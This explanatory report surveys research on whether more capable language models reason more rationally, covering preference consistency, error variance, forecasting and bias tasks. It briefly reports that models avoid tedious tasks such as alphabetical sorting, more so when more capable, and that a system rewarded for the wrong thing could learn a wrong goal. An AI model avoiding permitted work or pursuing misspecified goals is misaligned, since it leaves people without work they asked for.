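Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a system with extraordinary abilities and some lasting gaps is much more likely than one that outperforms people at virtually everything. A system with such gaps would not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, though it might be just as powerful in the areas where it excelled.

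### One capacity or many

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace many disputes about AI to an unstated disagreement over what intelligence is. Realists think a single universal process underlies all intelligence, and that scientists can discover it and rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists think there are many kinds of intelligence, each meaningful only in its own setting, so ranking dissimilar systems is impossible or meaningless.

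Realists and pluralists interpret the same evidence differently. When larger models do better on a wide range of tests, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see improvement on those particular tests. Realists tend to blame a system's failures on too little data or computing power, while pluralists tend to blame a basic mismatch between the system and the task. Realists worry mainly about superintelligence, and pluralists about separate threats in different areas.

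One of the paper's examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking how far and in which direction it has walked. This works well in a desert without landmarks but would fail in a forest full of obstacles. Realists answer that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a good route under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists reply that "finding a route" is our description of what the ant does, not a problem that exists independently of us.

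If pluralists count any way of thinking that suits its environment as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that pluralists may do better to study other properties of AI systems, such as how dangerous they are.

Many researchers hold views in between. Hendrycks and colleagues add their ten scores together, as a realist would, but warn that the total can be misleading. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale but still compare how well systems achieve particular goals. Chen rejects IQ scores for AI but wants one definition of intelligence for people and machines.

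### Adding rationality to the definition

If Hendrycks and colleagues added rationality as an eleventh domain with the same weight as the others, GPT-5's total would be 52% with no marks for rationality and 61% with full marks. The total would change little, but the threshold would become harder to reach. A system with full marks in the ten existing domains and half marks for rationality would score 95% and no longer count as an AGI.

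The designers would also have to choose a pass mark. People in the Atlanta study got most of the conjunction problems wrong, so a machine could match human performance while breaking a basic rule of probability most of the time. If the designers required the normative answer every time, most well-educated adults could not meet the standard, and the definition would no longer describe human-level ability.

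Testing for framing effects might be easier with machines than with people, because a person who has seen one description of the health programme would remember it when shown the other. A tester can show a system one description, then start a new session and show it the other. As long as the system keeps no memory between sessions, its first answer can't influence its second.

For Gignac and Szodorai, the question would be whether rationality tests correlate with the other tests. None of the 12 tests in the study of 591 models measured calibration, framing or myside bias. If 12 ordinary tests all correlated with one another at 0.73, the largest component would account for 75% of the variance. Adding 12 bias tests that correlate at only 0.20 with one another and with the ordinary tests would reduce that share to 41%, making the intelligence of the same systems look much less general.

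Chen's definition includes something close to rationality. It combines the ability to predict accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions, much as theories of rationality combine well-founded beliefs with effective choices. The match is inexact because accurate predictions can come from better information rather than good reasoning.

Rationality may also be the best candidate for a standard that applies to every intelligent system. In any environment, incoherent probabilities expose a person or a machine to bets that are certain to lose money. Pluralists can answer that avoiding such losses is a minimal requirement that does not settle what a system should believe or want.

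Pluralists can also appeal to research on bounded rationality. Oldenburg and colleagues cite Lieder and Griffiths for the idea that different limits on time, memory and energy make different strategies best. A realist would reply that these limits change which strategy is best but not the standard for judging it, which is to keep time spent and mistakes, taken together, as low as possible.

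## Whether more capable AI systems reason more rationally

More capable AI systems reason more rationally in some ways but not in others. More capable language models contradict themselves less when choosing between outcomes, and they do better on probability problems. Their forecasts of real events have also improved, though forecasting scores alone don't show whether their confidence has become better calibrated. There is no clear sign that they resist anchoring or framing better, or that they become steadier on the hardest tasks. The main study of steadiness used tasks with known answers, so it did not test whether a system would keep to an open-ended goal.

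### Consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preference cycles (X over Y, Y over Z, but Z over X) in 23 language models. A "preference" here is a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model wants anything. The researchers used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked each model which of two events it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

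If a model chose at random, its preferences would form a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets produced a cycle. The rate fell steeply as models' scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Mazeika and colleagues then estimated utilities from the choices. A model's answer can change from one attempt to the next, so they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around an average, following a bell curve. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

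P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ is its standard deviation, and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Suppose x has an average utility of 1.0 and y of 0.4, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8. The fraction is 0.6 / 1, so the model should choose x about 73% of the time. The more capable the model, the better the utilities estimated from some of its choices predicted the others.

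More capable models also came closer to valuing gambles as expected utility theory requires, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as the chance of a particular election result. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

On choices between money now and money later, however, more capable models answered more like people. Their answers fitted a hyperbolic curve better and an exponential curve worse. On an exponential curve, each month of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same percentage. On a hyperbolic curve, the percentage is largest for the first month and shrinks after that, which can make plans inconsistent. Suppose a sum that arrives after t months is worth 1 / (1 + 0.2t) of its face value. Then $1,100 in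 a month is worth $917, less than $1,000 now. But $1,100 in thirteen months is worth $306, while $1,000 in twelve months is worth $294. Someone with these preferences would plan to wait for the larger sum, then change their mind after twelve months, when they could have the $1,000 immediately.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret the hyperbolic curve as a sign that the models give considerable weight to the distant future. The curve also suggests that capability can bring a model closer to a human inconsistency. The researchers did not observe a change of mind directly, because one option was always an immediate $1,000.

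Consistent preferences can also be hard to defend. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and a check for consistency alone would not identify this as a mistake.

### Objections to the preference tests

Mazeika and colleagues mainly asked models what they preferred, so the answers had no consequences for the models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made them start on the one they chose. Some pairs were Quora-style questions, and others were work assignments from GDPval, a set of realistic professional tasks. On the questions, more capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67.

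This result is harder to interpret because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. Mazeika and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent between the outcomes, even though its choices depended on the order, which is irrelevant.

Wang and colleagues counted cycles without correcting for the order of the options, then repeated the analysis excluding models that strongly favoured one position. The correlation on the questions weakened to −0.60, among 14 models. On the work assignments it was only −0.25, among 13 models, and not statistically distinguishable from zero. They consider the full results more representative, since a model whose choices depend on the order of the options is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable, but part of the trend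 may come from more capable models being less affected by the order of the options, rather than ranking the tasks more consistently.

A consistent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) estimated utilities for seven recent models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The figure was 93.6% for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, so recent models differ little on this measure. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman then tried to use the models' preferences to improve their work and found no reliable effect. Similarly, a salesman might always rank a holiday in Italy above one in Norway but sell no more when Italy is the prize.

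Models are also less consistent about how much things are worth than about how they rank. Developers sometimes ask a language model how much a particular person would pay for various things, then use the answers to act on that person's behalf. A model that answers $50 for a lamp and $30 for a chair should also value swapping the chair for the lamp at $20. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested such combinations and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the answers. These were judgements about someone else's preferences, so they don't contradict the finding that models are consistent when ranking outcomes by their own preferences.

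Consistency in simple choices therefore does track capability across models, although the trend is less secure for realistic work than for survey-style questions.

### Random and systematic errors

Instrumental rationality also requires an agent to keep pursuing its goal from one step to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by looking at how models fail. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

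error = bias² + variance.

"Bias" here is a statistical term for the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, not a thinking error such as anchoring. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 90 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance.

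Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the model that always answers 90 and 1 for the one that alternates. A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would score low, while one that failed in a different way each time would score high.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Harder questions take more reasoning, but this does not seem to fully explain the result. When the researchers split the attempts at each science question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer attempts were also more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

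They suggest that small deviations build up when nothing corrects them. If a system has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and never recovers, it will complete 10 steps without a slip 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. Averaging several attempts reduces the problem, and variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. Averaging doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

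The effect of model size depended on task difficulty. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less random than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were at least as random, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance.

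Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the model's answers vary less. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, so its incoherence is 40%. A larger model with a squared bias of 10 and a variance of 20 has an incoherence of 67%, even though its answers are closer to the right one on average and vary less. In the experiments with Qwen3, larger models performed better at every level of difficulty, with the largest gains on the hardest questions.

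The findings are therefore weak evidence that more capable models pursue goals less steadily, but better evidence about what failures will look like. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced systems to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They make an exception for cases where developers reward the wrong thing, since a capable system would then learn the wrong goal well.

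Measuring bias with this method requires a known right answer, so the researchers used exam questions and programs that either pass their tests or fail. For open-ended questions, they could measure how much the answers varied, but not how far they were from a goal. The models are also from 2025, and more capable ones have since replaced them.

### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting questions have a known answer eventually, but no model can have read it when it makes the forecast. In 2023, Philipp Schoenegger and Peter Park entered GPT-4 in a live forecasting tournament, where it did not significantly outperform someone who gives every event a 50% chance. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes that study, also gives early results from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions:

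| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.121 |
| Leading models of 2024, shown the human crowd's forecast | 0.122 |
| Leading models of 2024, not shown it | 0.136 |

These Brier scores count only the squared error on "yes", so they are half what they would be on the Good Judgment Project's scale. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. The models did much better than that, but no better than the general public, even when the models were given the crowd's forecast.

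Later systems have done better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that an AI forecasting system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy on ForecastBench. However, the developers were evaluating their own product, and there may have been too few questions to reveal a difference.

Betting markets set a higher standard, because their odds combine the judgements of many people with money at stake. Ding and colleagues asked four AI agents with web access to forecast every match of the 2026 football World Cup. None of the agents had a better Brier score than the betting market, according to *AI World Cup 2026* (2026), which describes several such projects.

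A model can improve its Brier score, where lower is better, without becoming better calibrated. Suppose a model gives 90% to each of ten events and seven of them happen. Its score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25. If it had given 70% each time, it would have scored 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is due to overconfidence. The model could improve its score by as much if it found information about which events would not happen, and remain just as overconfident about everything else. A model with a good search engine may therefore beat one without it even if both are equally poorly calibrated.

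Forecasting accuracy has thus risen with capability, but these scores don't show how much calibration has contributed. To find out, researchers would have to group each model's forecasts by stated probability and check how often the events in each group happened.

### Classic problems and new ones

Earlier language models made many of the same mistakes as people on bias tasks. GPT-3 gave the wrong answer to the Linda problem. According to *CogBias* (2026), Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found in a 2024 experiment that GPT-4 neglected base rates and broke the conjunction rule about as often as people do. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of its judgements, compared with 58.5% for people.

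AI models have not improved on every kind of problem. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 16 classic questions to 12 models from 2023 and 2024. On the ten questions about beliefs, such as those on the use of base rates, the larger and newer models were more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly rational on all ten, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two.

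The other six questions were about preferences. In one, a person who has been given $1,000 chooses between a further $500 for certain and a 50% chance of a further $1,000. In a second version, the person has been given $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer the same choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and having an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first version and gamble in the second.

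On these questions, the larger and newer models were more likely to repeat the human pattern. Claude 3 Opus did so on four of the six, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku on three, and the older Claude 2 on one. Bini and colleagues suggest this is partly because developers train models on human feedback, rewarding answers people like.

Memorization is another possible explanation. The text used to train language models includes textbooks and articles about these questions, so a model may answer the Linda problem correctly because the solution appeared many times in its training data.

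Memorization might explain both trends that Bini and colleagues found. An article about a belief problem usually explains the correct answer, whereas an article about a preference problem reports what most people chose. A model that had memorized more of its training text would then look more rational on belief problems and more human on preference problems. In one experiment, the researchers gave the models a summary of the paper that made several of the preference problems famous and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. Rational answers to three of the problems fell by about 29%, which suggests that text about a bias can make a model more likely to show it.

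Altered problems help separate memory from reasoning. Jhang reports that when Chadimová and colleagues replaced the key words in a modified Linda problem with meaningless codes, the models made fewer mistakes. At least some of the original errors therefore came from what the words suggested, as they seem to in people.

Researchers can also check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, a test with no published solution to memorize. For any two events A and B, the probability of A plus the probability of B should equal the probability of both plus the probability of at least one. If a model estimates a 40% chance of rain, 30% of strong wind, 20% of both and 60% of at least one, its answers are inconsistent, because the first two add up to 70% and the last two to 80%. Zhu and Griffiths found that such inconsistencies were smaller in larger models.

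Bini and colleagues ran a similar test, in which they showed six models graphs of hundreds of randomly generated number series and asked for the next values. People doing this tend to overestimate how long a high or low value will last. The smaller models made the same mistake. The larger models were close to the right answer for the next value but made the mistake when predicting five steps ahead.

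Jhang tested some of the newest models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on newly written problems. The base-rate problems were 24 stories about tests with known error rates. In one version, a test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others, and the base rate is 10%, so a positive result has a 50% chance of being correct. In preliminary trials the models were already so accurate on these problems that they had little room to improve.

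Although the stories were new, these models could have learned the method, Bayes' rule, from thousands of worked examples. Applying a rule learned this way still counts as rational reasoning, since people also learn it from examples. In Stanovich's terms, the models have the mindware. But a problem that states a base rate and two error rates makes it fairly obvious which rule to use, so it tests knowledge of the rule more than the ability to notice when it is needed.

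Jhang also found that irrelevant context could still affect models with near-perfect arithmetic. In a later experiment, asking models for a weight with each of several estimates, instead of the estimates alone, increased their average error on base-rate problems by 2.75 percentage points and widened the gap between their answers to differently framed questions by 3.88 points. The form of the answer should not affect a probability. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) similarly reports that biases researchers have reduced in one context often return in another.

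Findings on anchoring conflict. Huang and colleagues compared 11 models in 2025 and found less anchoring in the larger ones and in those that reason step by step before answering. Lou and Sun found in 2026 that stronger GPT models were still prone to anchoring, even when told to ignore the anchoring number.

### What a correlation across models means

Psychologists who correlate IQ with rationality compare people whose abilities nobody designed, whereas AI models differ because their developers trained them with different data, computing power and rewards. A company that improves a model's mathematics may also train it to avoid well-known biases. Capability and rationality would then rise together across models even if neither affected the other.

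A model's biases also depend on how it is trained, not only on how capable it is. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites work by Itzhak and colleagues showing that training a model to follow instructions can give it biases it didn't have before. Mazeika and colleagues reduced a model's political bias by retraining it to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. A developer can therefore change a model's preferences without waiting for a more capable model. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that a language model can look irrational because people judge it by a standard that differs from its training goal.

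Developers' intentions don't explain everything, however. No company would want its product to avoid tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, but Wang and colleagues found that models did, and that more capable models avoided them more.

The size of a correlation across models is also hard to compare with one across people. The 20 models in Wang and colleagues' study ranged from 12 to 57 on an index of capability, and correlations tend to be larger across a wide range like this than across a narrow range of students. The correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67. If the models were independent, it could plausibly lie between −0.32 and −0.86, but they weren't, since several came from the same companies. So this figure can't show that capability and consistency are more closely related in machines than IQ and rationality are in people, where the Atlanta study found a correlation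 of 0.54.

### More reasoning in the same model

A better way to test whether reasoning ability makes a system more rational is to switch reasoning on and off in a single model and keep everything else the same. Researchers can do this with some language models, though psychologists can't do it with people's capacity for deliberate thought. Kraishan did it with GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. For the DeepSeek and Qwen families, he had to compare a model that always reasons before answering with a related one that does not.

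The models answered 30 questions about business decisions, five for each of six biases. Every question had two versions that were meant to differ only in something irrelevant, such as a number that could serve as an anchor. The bias score is the shift in the average answer between versions, divided by the length of the answer scale. If an anchor moves the average from 5 to 6.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, the score is 0.16. A positive score means the average answer moved in the same direction as people's answers do.

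Reasoning did not reduce the size of the shifts in any of the four families. In GPT-5.1, the average shift in either direction was 0.24 without reasoning and 0.30 with it. Across all four families, reasoning increased the average shift by 0.03, with a plausible range from a decrease of 0.01 to an increase of 0.07.

Anchoring was the only bias that clearly affected the models in the same direction as humans, with an average score of 0.16. Framing affected them in the opposite direction, with a score of −0.34. A researcher who tested only for the human framing effect would conclude that the models were unbiased, even though the wording strongly affected their answers.

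The result for loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, is less clear. It had the largest average score, −0.59, but Kraishan remarks that someone who simply maximised the expected amount of money would produce the same reversal. If it is sensible for such a person to answer the two versions differently, the shift is not a bias, and counting it as one exaggerates how irrational the models are.

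The amount of extra reasoning was also small. Models produce text in tokens, which are usually short words or parts of words. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens of reasoning on average, whatever limit Kraishan set, and Claude Haiku 4.5 used at most 620. The experiment therefore can't show what several pages of reasoning would do for these two models. DeepSeek and Qwen averaged between about 1,300 and 1,600 tokens, but the additional reasoning did not reliably reduce their biases either.

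Kraishan also tried telling the models to repeat every number in the question before answering. Average anchoring fell on all five anchoring questions, but only by 0.015 overall, and with so few questions the reduction was not quite statistically significant.
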